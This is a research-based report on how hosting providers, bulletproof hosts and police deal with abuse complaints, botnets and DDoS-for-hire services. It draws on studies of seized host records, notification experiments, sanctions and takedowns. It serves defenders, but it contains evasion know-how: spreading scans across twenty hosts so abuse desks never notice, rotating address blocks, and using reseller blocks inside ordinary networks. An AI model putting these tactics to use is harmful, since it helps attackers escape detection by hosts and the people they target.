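The host handled reports of child sexual abuse material much better towards the end of the period. It passed on 66% of them in 2019 and 85% in 2020, when the Dutch justice ministry was putting pressure on bad hosts. It also set up a website where organisations could file takedown requests, and 94% of the reports filed there led to a swift notification. Over the nine years, only 16% of reports from the British hotline and 24% of those from the Dutch hotline did.

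The portal probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because government pressure grew at about the same time and the organisations that used the portal may have been ones the host already took seriously. The host told customers that it forwarded these complaints only because the authorities demanded it. It also used the portal as a reason to ignore other mail. CyberTip, a Canadian hotline, kept sending emails and received over 38,000 automatic replies telling it to use the website.

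Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whom the host had terminated, all over DDoS attacks. A DDoS attack from inside the network slows other customers' connections, and the host's own monitoring could detect it without a complaint. In one 2012 case, the host limited the connection speed of a server that had been attacking for a few hours.

Customers who mainly harmed outsiders could stay. A reseller with more than 18,000 reports for malware, phishing or brute-force attacks remained a customer throughout. In December 2014, the host shut down all the servers of another reseller, which had 3,764 such reports, and accused it of sheltering criminals. The reseller protested that the abuse desk had never sent it reports about those servers. After some negotiation, the host and the reseller resumed business as usual. The operator of several image-hosting sites drew 585 reports of child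 sexual abuse material over four years and usually responded to the notifications, but the abuse continued until the police forced the host to shut a site down.

### Experiments with the reports themselves

The host's records can't show whether Netcraft succeeded because of its name or its evidence, since its reports had both. Experiments can separate the two by changing only one.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) randomly assigned websites that were spreading malware to receive a detailed notice explaining why the site appeared to be infected, a minimal notice, or no notice. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with none. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Minimal notices worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source made no difference.

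Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, varied the sender of abuse reports. They sent the same detailed text about websites infected by the Asprox botnet to the hosts and the sites' owners. The reports came from an unknown individual with a Gmail address, from Delft University of Technology, or from StopBadware, an established anti-malware organisation. The table gives the share of sites that were clean after 16 days, in two waves of the attack.

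| Sender | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 35% of 17 sites | 26% of 229 sites |
| Individual | 70% of 23 sites | 49% of 57 sites |
| University | 65% of 17 sites | 44% of 61 sites |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 sites | 48% of 62 sites |

A notice from any of the three senders clearly helped, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The first wave was too small to rule out an advantage for StopBadware. In the larger second wave, the individual's notices worked just as well as StopBadware's.

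The host seems to have mattered more than the sender. InMotion cleaned all 14 of its infected sites in the sample, while OVH cleaned about 21% of its 38. Of 480 abuse contacts, 89 replied, and only 11 of those replies clearly came from a human.

These results seem to conflict with the seized records, where the sender made a very large difference. But no sender in the experiment threatened consequences, and Çetin and colleagues suggest that a sender with power over the host might have more influence. The senders also used new email accounts, so hosts had no experience of their reliability, whereas Netcraft had years to build a reputation. The experiment shows that an impressive name on a first email achieves little, which is compatible with Spamhaus getting results through its blocklist.

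The hosts also differed. Çetin and colleagues wrote to many ordinary hosts about customers who were mostly victims, and a stranger with good evidence could persuade some of those hosts to act. Many of the Dutch host's customers probably knew what their servers were doing, so evidence alone may have given it less reason to act. All three studies are consistent with the idea that detailed, reliable evidence helps. The Dutch records also show that a reluctant host responds to threats to its business.

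Other studies support parts of this explanation. Çetin and colleagues cite earlier work on control servers for the ZeuS malware, which found that servers on public lists came down 2.8 times faster than those known only to a private company. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a project that publicly ranked networks by the amount of spam they sent. Spam fell by 15.9% on the networks it exposed, but the worst offenders seemed indifferent.

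Google has more leverage because it can warn people away from a site. Li, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Remedying Web Hijacking*, examined 760,935 incidents and found that contacting website owners directly raised the likelihood of a clean-up by over 50%. That is good evidence for telling victims they have been hacked, but weak evidence about customers who are attackers. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a less encouraging test on attackers' servers. Researchers reported 19 long-lived servers that infected visitors' computers, but only seven reports got a response, and disconnecting a server took 4.3 days on average.

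Hosts can also be too trusting. In another experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues describe, researchers sent false complaints to 22 hosts, and three suspended the account or warned the customer despite the lack of evidence. If hosts acted automatically on every complaint, an attacker could use fake reports to knock a competitor or a victim offline.

### How far the findings apply

Bijmans and colleagues studied one bad host and are reluctant to generalise from it. Most hosts probably pass on more than 2.6% of their reports. But even a conscientious host has reason to ignore automated mail if it is short of staff.

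The researchers hesitate to call even this host "bulletproof", a term for hosts that knowingly shelter abusive customers and ignore most complaints. They found minimal effort to stop abuse, but no clear plan to enable it. Outsiders would have had trouble judging its intentions. One supposed sign of a malicious network is that it announces blocks of addresses to the internet for only a short time. At this host, 43% of the announcements lasted less than half a year, compared with 81% at one reputable Dutch host.

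The data end in 2020. Since then, EU law has given priority to reports from approved organisations, which may have changed how some desks sort their mail. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has reviewed bulletproof and bad hosting and promised to tell parliament more about possible solutions in 2026, so it evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

The more important limitation is that the 2.6% doesn't measure how much abuse was taken down, because notifying a customer doesn't guarantee removal. Some customers deleted the reported files, while others probably did nothing or moved. In one football-streaming case, the host contacted the customer to suggest a "more offshore" server address instead of asking them to stop the stream. Content could also be removed without a notification, because from 2015 the host required streaming customers to put a complaint tool on their own websites.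 Any removals made that way don't appear in the host's records.

### What this means for complaints about agents

Complaints about an AI agent will mostly concern scans and failed logins, and software will write many of them. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a study of email security, describes a scan of mail servers across the internet from a clearly labelled machine with its own abuse address. The scan drew 89 emails, 52 of them generated by intrusion-detection software. It was harmless, but an attacker's agent could trigger the same automatic complaint, so the abuse desk would have little to tell the two apart.

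At the Dutch host, such a complaint would probably have gotten no response. The response rate for brute-force attacks was likely well below the 8.6% for their category, because many of the category's reports came from Fail2Ban and rarely got a response, while reports from Netcraft and PhishLabs raised the average. Any response would probably also have come too late, since the median notification in that category took 67.7 hours, more than ten times as long as the agents in Google's case needed to collect their credentials.

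The host did occasionally contact customers about scanning when an extraordinary number of reports arrived in a short time. In July 2020 it told one customer that complaints were coming in every hour and that scanning was allowed only if people could opt out and the server had a page explaining the scanning. An agent that scans at full speed from one server might attract similar attention. If it spread the same work over twenty hosts, each abuse desk would receive only a small share of the reports, and they might never stand out.

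Victims may therefore do better to send their data to an organisation such as Spamhaus than to the host, as Bijmans and colleagues recommend. Spamhaus can combine reports from many networks, and the host has a reason to listen to it. A Spamhaus listing may come too late to stop a fast agent, but if Spamhaus extends it to the surrounding addresses, the host still faces consequences after the attacker has left. That gives the host a reason to check new customers more carefully, which would make it harder for the attacker to come back.

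Better evidence should help hosts that are willing to act. A desk could check a complaint about a scan against its own traffic records, which should show a server contacting thousands of unrelated addresses. The Dutch host already monitored its network for DDoS attacks but had less reason to look for scans, which don't slow down its other customers.

Getting evidence to the desk is becoming harder. Grobecker (2026), in *Abuse mailboxes are increasingly no longer monitored*, complains that more and more providers are replacing their mailboxes with web forms, some with over 20 fields. The forms keep out spam, but also automated reports, including those in a standard format that software can read. Grobecker proposes a shared system in which networks sign their reports, so that hosts can verify who sent each report and filter out senders who abuse the system.

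Signatures would let a sender build the track record that the new accounts in the Çetin experiment lacked. They could also make it safer for a host to automate its response to reliable senders, and automation is probably necessary against an agent that changes servers within minutes. But in the discussion that Grobecker started, Serge Droz replied that processing complaints mostly benefits others, and that hosts that don't process them now won't bother with a new system unless ignoring complaints becomes more expensive than handling them.

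## Hosts that ignore reports: disconnection, seizure and sanctions across borders

If a host faces no consequences for ignoring complaints, somebody else has to impose them. Its upstream networks can disconnect it, police can seize its servers, and governments can forbid companies to do business with it. All three have happened to bulletproof hosts. Their customers usually found servers elsewhere, so the value of each measure depends on how long the move took and how much they had to pay.

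### Disconnecting McColo

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, California. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) reports that McColo's customers ran botnets, fake pharmacies and sites with child sexual abuse images, and that complaints to the company achieved little. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports that the people in charge were in Moscow. Spamhaus and others had been warning about them for several years.

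The Washington Post investigated the hosting company McColo with the help of botnet researchers and showed its findings to McColo's two upstream networks, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both cut McColo off on 11 November 2008. Six major botnets lost contact with their control servers, and the infected machines stopped sending spam.

Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts, and Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, put the drop at 70%. Spamhaus thinks the lowest figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past a blocklist. Blocklists already stopped most botnet spam, so these companies' counts fell only slightly. Clayton found an equally uneven effect at a British internet provider. One of its filters, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, went from blocking up to 900,000 messages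 a day to blocking about 50,000.

On 15 November, McColo found a reseller that connected it to the European network Telia. The infected machines sent spam again until Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later. This makes it very likely that the original disconnection caused the earlier fall in spam.

The drop in spam after McColo's disconnection lasted about four months. Symantec's *State of Spam Report* (April 2009) put spam at 91% of its earlier volume, and Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) found that it had fully recovered by the second half of March. Both companies sold spam filters and had reason to stress that spam was still a problem, but an academic study, *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), also found a full recovery. If spam fell by 70% and then rose in a straight line for 19 weeks, the disconnection spared people about six and a half weeks' worth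 of spam at the old rate, which is a large effect for a decision by the two companies that cut McColo off.

Later disconnections achieved less. Spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Google had suspected since the McColo case that spammers were building sturdier botnets and keeping their volume down to avoid exposing another host. Botnet operators also had experience moving between hosts, since many of McColo's control servers had come from Atrivo, another American host, which went offline weeks before McColo did.

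McColo was an unusually good target because so many criminals kept their control servers there and it had only two connections to the internet. An attacker who ran all their AI agents from one such host would take the same risk, but few attackers would need to rely on a single host.

### Small blocks inside ordinary networks

*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes how many bulletproof hosts gave up their own networks and became resellers, renting small blocks of addresses from ordinary hosting companies. A network full of abuse is easy to blocklist or disconnect, but a bad block inside a legitimate company's network is much safer because cutting off the company would also cut off its other customers.

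Becoming a reseller took very little effort. The researchers applied to two companies using a fake name and address and a working phone number. One company checked the number with a text message. The other required a call, which was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had a server and a small block of IP addresses from each, for $79 and $215 a month.

This arrangement was already normal in July 2016. Of 30,000 blocklisted addresses the researchers examined, only 50 belonged to networks with a reputation for bulletproof hosting.

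To find the bad blocks, the team trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. The classifier used public registration records, the reputation of the surrounding network, and records of which domain names had pointed to each block, with rapid turnover being one warning sign. Between December 2015 and August 2016, it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks. On a typical day, about a tenth of the blocks it examined looked malicious.

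In tests on well-labelled examples, the classifier found 98% of the bad blocks, and only 1.5% of those it flagged were innocent. It did much worse on messier data. The more cautious version, which produced the 39,000, recognised a third of the 21 blocks where the researchers had bought servers from bulletproof hosts. That test was a little unfair, since one of the blocks belonged to Amazon and was presumably mostly innocent. The classifier took 130 days on average to flag a new block. It also ignored any block with ten or fewer domain names, so it would miss servers that only scan, which don't need a domain name.

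Customers often moved to a new address when one of these was blocklisted. For three of the researchers' own purchases, the bulletproof host gave them addresses in a different block after the old ones were blocklisted. Website names that moved between flagged blocks used three blocks on average and survived for 6.7 months. More recently, Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* describes criminals renting disposable virtual servers inside legitimate clouds and rotating their addresses to avoid blocklists.

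### The seizure of MaxiDed

MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica, left most of its server rentals to third parties. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of the company's records. The records are probably reliable, because they match data the police intercepted from the company's main server for over two years before seizing it.

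MaxiDed ran a marketplace where fourteen merchants advertised servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. The merchants ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would allow. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server, and MaxiDed took a 20% fee. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name and didn't know the merchants existed.

Cutting off the supply would have been very difficult because the servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these provided half of the servers sold for abuse, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives, and about 80% of the packages that allowed abuse were never sold. Registration records wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable companies, only 24% of the records showed that the company had passed the addresses on to somebody else, and none mentioned MaxiDed. This is a problem for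 the classifier that Alrwais and colleagues built, because it relies on those records to find the blocks.

Blocklists also had gaps. Spamhaus, which had the best coverage of the feeds the researchers checked for 2017, flagged only 696 of the 3,573 domains on MaxiDed's servers. Some of the others were innocent, but about two-thirds of the 6,782 people who bought a server over the seven years took at least one package that allowed abuse.

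The merchants' prices and what happened to the servers show how much pressure reached these customers. The table groups packages by the riskiest activity each one allowed.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Cut off early | Median days lost if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
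| Chained VPNs, dedicated file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Link-spam software, gambling, pharmacies, ignoring copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Internet-wide scanning | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking source addresses, typically for DDoS attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

These prices combine virtual and physical servers. Permission to abuse the server raised the median price by 40% for virtual servers and 54% for physical ones.

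M3AAWG puts port scanning at the bottom of its priority list, but the merchants evidently considered it risky, since few allowed it and those who did charged a lot. Yet the hosting companies cut off only 15% of the scanning servers early, about the same share as for servers on which MaxiDed allowed no abuse. Shorter leases probably explain part of this, since they leave less time for complaints to accumulate.

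Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down. Losing three days of a scanning server at $164 a month cost a customer about $16. Averaged over all scanning servers, including the 85% that were not shut down, the loss was about $2.50 per server. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages. MaxiDed also made money from complaints, in one case charging a customer a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on.

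Closing the marketplace removed all of this at once, which pressure on the 394 suppliers, however strong, was unlikely to do. But the merchants lost little beyond whatever MaxiDed still owed them. Two of them had supplied 89% of the packages that allowed abuse, and Noroozian and colleagues point out that they could move to another marketplace. Arresting those two might have done more lasting damage, although nobody could have identified them without MaxiDed's records.

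### The sanctions of 2025

Seizure requires police who can reach the servers and the people who run them. Western police can't easily arrest the operators of a host in Russia, so in 2025 their governments turned to sanctions.

On 11 February the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host (Baker McKenzie, *US, Australia and UK impose first coordinated sanctions under Trump Administration*). They accused it of supplying servers to LockBit, a ransomware group that had extracted more than $120 million from its victims (Associated Press, 2025). The United States also sanctioned two Zservers administrators. Britain sanctioned six Zservers members and the company's British front, XHOST (UK government, *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*).

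The US Treasury next sanctioned Aeza Group, also Russian, in an announcement titled *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* (1 July 2025). The sanctions also covered two related companies and four executives, and the Treasury worked with Britain's National Crime Agency to add a UK-registered shell company, according to European Pravda's *US imposes sanctions on Russian cyber group* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russian IT company Aeza Group over ransomware operations* reports that the Treasury accused Aeza of serving the password-stealing programs Meduza and Lumma, the BianLian ransomware group and a drug market called BlackSprut.

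The European Union sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, in May of that year, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Media Land in November.

Sanctions can work much like the McColo disconnection, but with legal force. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric chose to drop McColo in 2008 after embarrassing newspaper coverage of the host. The American sanctions on Aeza froze its property in the United States and prohibited Americans from dealing with it, so an American network that knowingly served Aeza after July 2025 would be breaking the law. Networks in countries that don't recognise the sanctions have no such obligation, and a host can deceive the others by operating through a new company.

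The sanctioned hosts used both of these escape routes. The security company Silent Push detected Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network after the July announcement. In November the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used for the move. Stark Industries' operators renamed the business and transferred its addresses to other companies within months.

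The authorities took over four months to sanction Hypercore, far longer than Aeza took to start using it. Still, the moves don't prove that the sanctions failed. Routing data show where a host's addresses have gone, but not how many customers it lost or what its new suppliers charged for the risk of dealing with it. No comparison like the 2008 spam counts is available for these hosts, so the sanctions' effect on the volume of attacks is unclear.

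### Deciding which networks to block

A network operator can refuse all traffic from a host it considers bulletproof without waiting for a government to act. But it has to identify such hosts first, and counting the abuse they produce isn't enough, because a count ignores the host's size. One classifier flagged 785 address blocks at AT&T, one of the largest American internet providers, and 717 at Psychz Networks, a hosting company. A ranking by count would put AT&T higher, even though the flagged blocks were only 0.06% of AT&T's total and 22% of Psychz's.

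*Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2018), by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, studied phishing across more than 45,000 hosting providers. Size and other basic features of the business explained 84% of the variation in abuse counts, before accounting for providers' efforts to prevent abuse. Dividing abuse counts by provider size helps, but a company that sells cheap web space to amateurs will still look worse than one that rents expensive servers to banks, even if both have good abuse desks.

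A host can also look less abusive than it is if it frequently reassigns its IP address blocks. At ColoCrossing, a company with a long history of abuse complaints, the classifier flagged only 44 of about 7,000 blocks. Alrwais and colleagues found that the company kept reassigning blocks, often to its own subsidiaries, so few stayed with one holder long enough to build up a bad record. They couldn't tell whether it did this to evade detection.

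The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in five other countries published advice on bulletproof hosts, *Bulletproof Defense*, on 19 November 2025. It also defines these hosts by their intent, which is hard to judge from outside. Bijmans and colleagues hesitated to judge intent even with the Dutch host's own records.

CISA gives two reasons not to block whole networks by default. Blocking harms innocent customers, and a bulletproof host can get a new network number from a registry in two to five business days, then move its addresses there. The host could presumably avoid any interruption by applying for the next number before it needs it.

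The guidance instead recommends a regularly updated list of addresses and ranges that are very likely to be malicious. Defenders should decide case by case whether to filter one address, a range or an entire network, record the reason, and give people a quick way to challenge a mistake. Internet providers should tell customers about the filters and consider letting them opt out.

CISA also suggests that providers agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts for exchanging traffic. For example, they could block all the malicious ranges in a network for 90 days, then ask its operator to show that the abusive customers are gone, and repeat the block if it can't. Like a wide Spamhaus listing, this would come too late to stop a fast agent but would give the operator a reason to vet its customers.

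Finally, the voluntary guidance recommends checking new customers' identities, for instance with a one-cent bank payment. Bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so CISA advises making the applicant send a code to the provider. That would be a stricter test than the text message that one company accepted in the reseller experiment.

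### Whether pressure makes attacks more expensive

Disconnection, seizure and sanctions rarely stop a determined customer for long, but they might still make crime less profitable. Prices give this view some support. Around 2016, Alrwais and colleagues found bulletproof hosts charging about $10 a month for a virtual server that tolerated copyright infringement and $250 for one that tolerated botnets. One host asked $650 for a physical server with protection against Spamhaus listings, a service it could not charge for if the listings were harmless.

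MaxiDed's records show what customers bought, so they are better evidence than advertised prices, and they suggest a smaller effect. Permission to scan raised the median price by about $114 a month. That might deter a hobbyist, but it won't deter an attacker who can collect thousands of credentials in an afternoon. MaxiDed sold 558 servers in its scanning category and 804 in the even more expensive category for faked source addresses.

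The cost would rise sharply if takedowns were faster. If a hosting company shut down each scanning server after one day, and the attacker had to prepay a month for every replacement, continuous scanning from one server would cost about $4,900 a month instead of $164. Scanning from twenty would cost almost $100,000. Attackers would look for shorter leases, which clouds that bill by the hour already offer, and anyone using a stolen account or a hijacked server pays nothing. Faster takedowns would therefore work best against attackers who have to rent from specialists like MaxiDed.

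The marketplace itself looked more fragile than its customers. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and kept about $281,000, before paying for staff, offices or equipment. A 9% rise in its recorded costs would have wiped that out. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small increase in costs might have made the business unsustainable.

This argument is weakened by the other income MaxiDed's owners had from DepFile, a file-sharing service they ran that distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things. DepFile made $4.4 million over roughly the same period, using MaxiDed servers it never paid for. MaxiDed lost over $300,000 in 2017 and stayed open. The owners may have valued it mainly as a cheap and safe supply of servers for DepFile. If so, reducing MaxiDed's margins would have achieved little until its losses approached DepFile's profits.

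Pressure on payments had mixed results. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and MaxiDed abandoned it in 2018. By then its customers were paying large sums in bitcoin, and MaxiDed had added eight more cryptocurrencies.

Fear of prosecution may hurt such hosts' business more than any of this. MaxiDed advertised openly on the ordinary web and answered strangers' questions by live chat. When one of the researchers asked for a server for malware, spam and botnet control, the staff sent links. A host that expects arrest or sanctions has to be more secretive, which makes it harder to find customers and suppliers. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that a plausible threat could have this effect even where prosecution isn't possible.

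CISA hopes that more pressure will push criminals towards legitimate hosts that respond to complaints. This would help against scanning only if those hosts acted faster than MaxiDed's suppliers. Those suppliers were also ordinary hosting companies, and they let 85% of the scanning servers run to the end of the lease or beyond.

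## Botnets and DDoS-for-hire services: what happened after coordinated takedowns

Criminals who can move between hosts are hard to stop one server at a time. Police have therefore tried to take down whole services by seizing servers and domain names at many companies on the same day. Their main targets have been botnets and websites that sell DDoS attacks, and researchers have measured some of the results.

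### Why a botnet has a weak point

A botnet's owner usually can't connect to an infected computer directly, because home routers and firewalls block connections from outside, so the malware regularly contacts a command-and-control server for instructions. If police seize that server, or the domain name that leads to it, thousands of computers lose contact at once, as they did after McColo's disconnection. Investigators often point the seized name at a machine of their own, called a sinkhole, which records the address of every infected computer that connects. The computers stay infected, so the owner can regain control of them if the malware has another way to find a server.

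Many botnets have a backup way to receive commands. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) describes GameOver Zeus, a password-stealing botnet whose infected machines passed commands to each other. A machine that lost touch with the others tried a list of 1,000 automatically generated domain names, which changed weekly, until one responded. A newer program, Aeternum C2, reads its commands from the Polygon blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. This leaves no central domain or hosting provider to target, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*.

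### The first takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

DDoS-for-hire sites, often called booters, let customers with little technical skill knock a website or a rival gamer offline for about $10 to $20 a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how police action affected the number of attacks. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. The study used a network of decoy servers to record these requests, and also collected the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers.

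The team fitted a model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and for seasonal patterns such as school holidays. Attacks fell well below the expected level in five periods, each following a widely reported event. The last column below is the average fall multiplied by the length of the period, which gives the number of weeks' worth of attacks each event may have prevented.

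| Event | Average fall | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of the Mirai botnet's authors and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
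| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

By this measure, the removal of the HackForums section where booters advertised achieved the most, although police seized nothing. The forum's owner removed it after a phone call from an FBI agent. Customers then had trouble finding a booter that worked.

The researchers first identified falls in attacks and then looked for events that could explain them, so some of the matches may be coincidence. The differences between countries make the Webstresser result more convincing. After police arrested Webstresser's alleged administrators in Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

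The December 2018 seizures took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. The third then held about 60% of the market, and growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from internet providers and exchange points, and also found only a temporary fall, with one booter quickly returning on a new domain.

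Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reduce demand instead. From December 2017 to June 2018 it bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American addresses kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. It worked on young people who thought booters were more or less legal, so it would probably do little against someone who uses an agent to steal credentials.

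### Why the second wave did less than the first

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, the National Crime Agency and the Dutch police began a much larger operation, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then active. They seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT and booters' self-reported totals. Some of the researchers had helped the police rank the targets, but their conclusions about the operation were not favourable.

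The table shows the first wave's effect. Its two right-hand columns convert the statistical model's coefficients into percentages. For instance, a coefficient of −0.499 means that attacks ran at e^(−0.499), or 61%, of the expected level, a fall of 39%.

| Data source | Weekly attacks before and after | Modelled change, first wave | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
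| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks (the type typical of booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Attacks often decline around Christmas. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, Hopscotch and NETSCOUT recorded drops in UDP attacks about as large as those after the seizures. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect, and their figures suggest that the true effect could be much smaller. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Hopscotch runs from a 3% drop to a 62% drop.

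Whatever the cause, the fall lasted six weeks at most. Vu and colleagues say the 2018 effect lasted about as long, but the study they cite, by Collier and colleagues, put it at ten weeks.

The effect on the booters is clearer. Of the 48 seized in the first wave, 23 never came back. Two of their operators gave up openly, advertising their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest quit quietly. One Telegram message posted the day after the seizures described the income as risky and unsustainable. The other 25 booters returned after a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly identical names. Their new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

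Attacks recovered despite the takedowns. The two largest booters (DDoS-for-hire services), which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small booters appeared. Police had left one booter alone because its hosting and domains were both outside the United States.

The second wave had no significant effect in any of the data. It was smaller, and nine of its eleven targets had already come back from the first wave, so the less committed operators were mostly gone. All eleven returned after a median of 42 hours. This was longer than in the first wave, but operators got their sites running only two hours after registering a new domain, compared with eight before. They also depended less on American companies, with 69% of the seized domains registered in the United States, down from 88%. The samples are too small to prove that operators had learned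 to recover faster, but preparation is a plausible explanation.

Both waves mainly seized domain names. An operator who still had the booter's software and working attack servers could reopen by buying another name and announcing it on the messaging service Telegram. Some of the booters' automated customers did not adjust to the seizures. One was still requesting three-hour attacks from a seized domain months later, apparently without detecting that the attacks never happened. An AI agent that checks its results would probably detect the failure.

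In April 2026, police in 21 countries took down another 53 domains, arrested four people and sent over 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). These figures don't show whether attacks fell. The 2025 study's researchers have modest hopes for such operations. They write on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, that the aim is to make sure the market "never feels stable again".

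### TrickBot, Emotet and Lumma

Botnet takedowns have followed a similar course, though some of the interruptions lasted longer.

TrickBot stole banking passwords and gave ransomware gangs a way into company networks. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against it and worked with hosts and telecoms companies abroad to disable its servers. By Microsoft's count, they disabled 62 of the 69 servers first identified, and by 18 October they had also disabled 58 of the 59 the gang then tried to add. That is about as fast as defenders have ever kept up with re-hosting, but TrickBot survived until its operators abandoned it in early 2022.

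A coordinated takedown in January 2021 kept Emotet, a botnet that spread through infected email attachments, offline for about ten months. Police from eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people. The police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a file that removed the malware in April. This left Emotet's operators with no infected computers to recover, which seizing servers alone could not have done. In November 2021, TrickBot, a botnet that was still running, helped Emotet return. Researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet.

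The password stealer Lumma recovered much faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Microsoft had found it on 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. The security company Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity return to roughly its usual level during June and July.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, European and North American police have run a series of coordinated takedowns called Operation Endgame. The table gives official figures from the operation's website and three Eurojust announcements: *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) and *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). Those for the latest round come from *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen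 credentials* (Otto, 2026).

| Round | Main targets | Countries | Servers and domains | Action against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets | Not given | Not given | 4 arrests, 16 searches |
| May 2025 | New malware and successor groups | Not given | About 300 servers, 650 domains | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 10 | 1,025 servers | 1 arrest |
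| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 8 | 326 servers, 142 domains | None given |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 9 | 235 servers, 257 domains | None given |

The authorities described the June 2026 round as "severely crippling" the malware's distribution network. But a count of seized servers can't measure how much crime continued on other servers, and researchers have no data for Endgame equivalent to their attack counts for booters.

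The later rounds offer some evidence of recovery. The organisers said that the May 2025 round targeted successor groups that emerged after the 2024 takedowns. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that the malware DanaBot also resurfaced. Police targeted StealC, another password stealer, in June 2026 and took down 102 more of its servers in November.

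StealC's design makes it difficult to remove in one operation. According to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), each customer buys an installer and sets up their own control server. Seizing one server leaves the rest running, so police have to find them all. Some of the 102 servers may therefore have been running since before June, while others may be replacements.

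Endgame also removed malware from websites that had been infecting their visitors, 14,971 in the June round and 681 in the November round. The malware's operators can reinfect those sites, but they have to break into each one again, which is more work than renting a server.

### How long control servers last, and where they are

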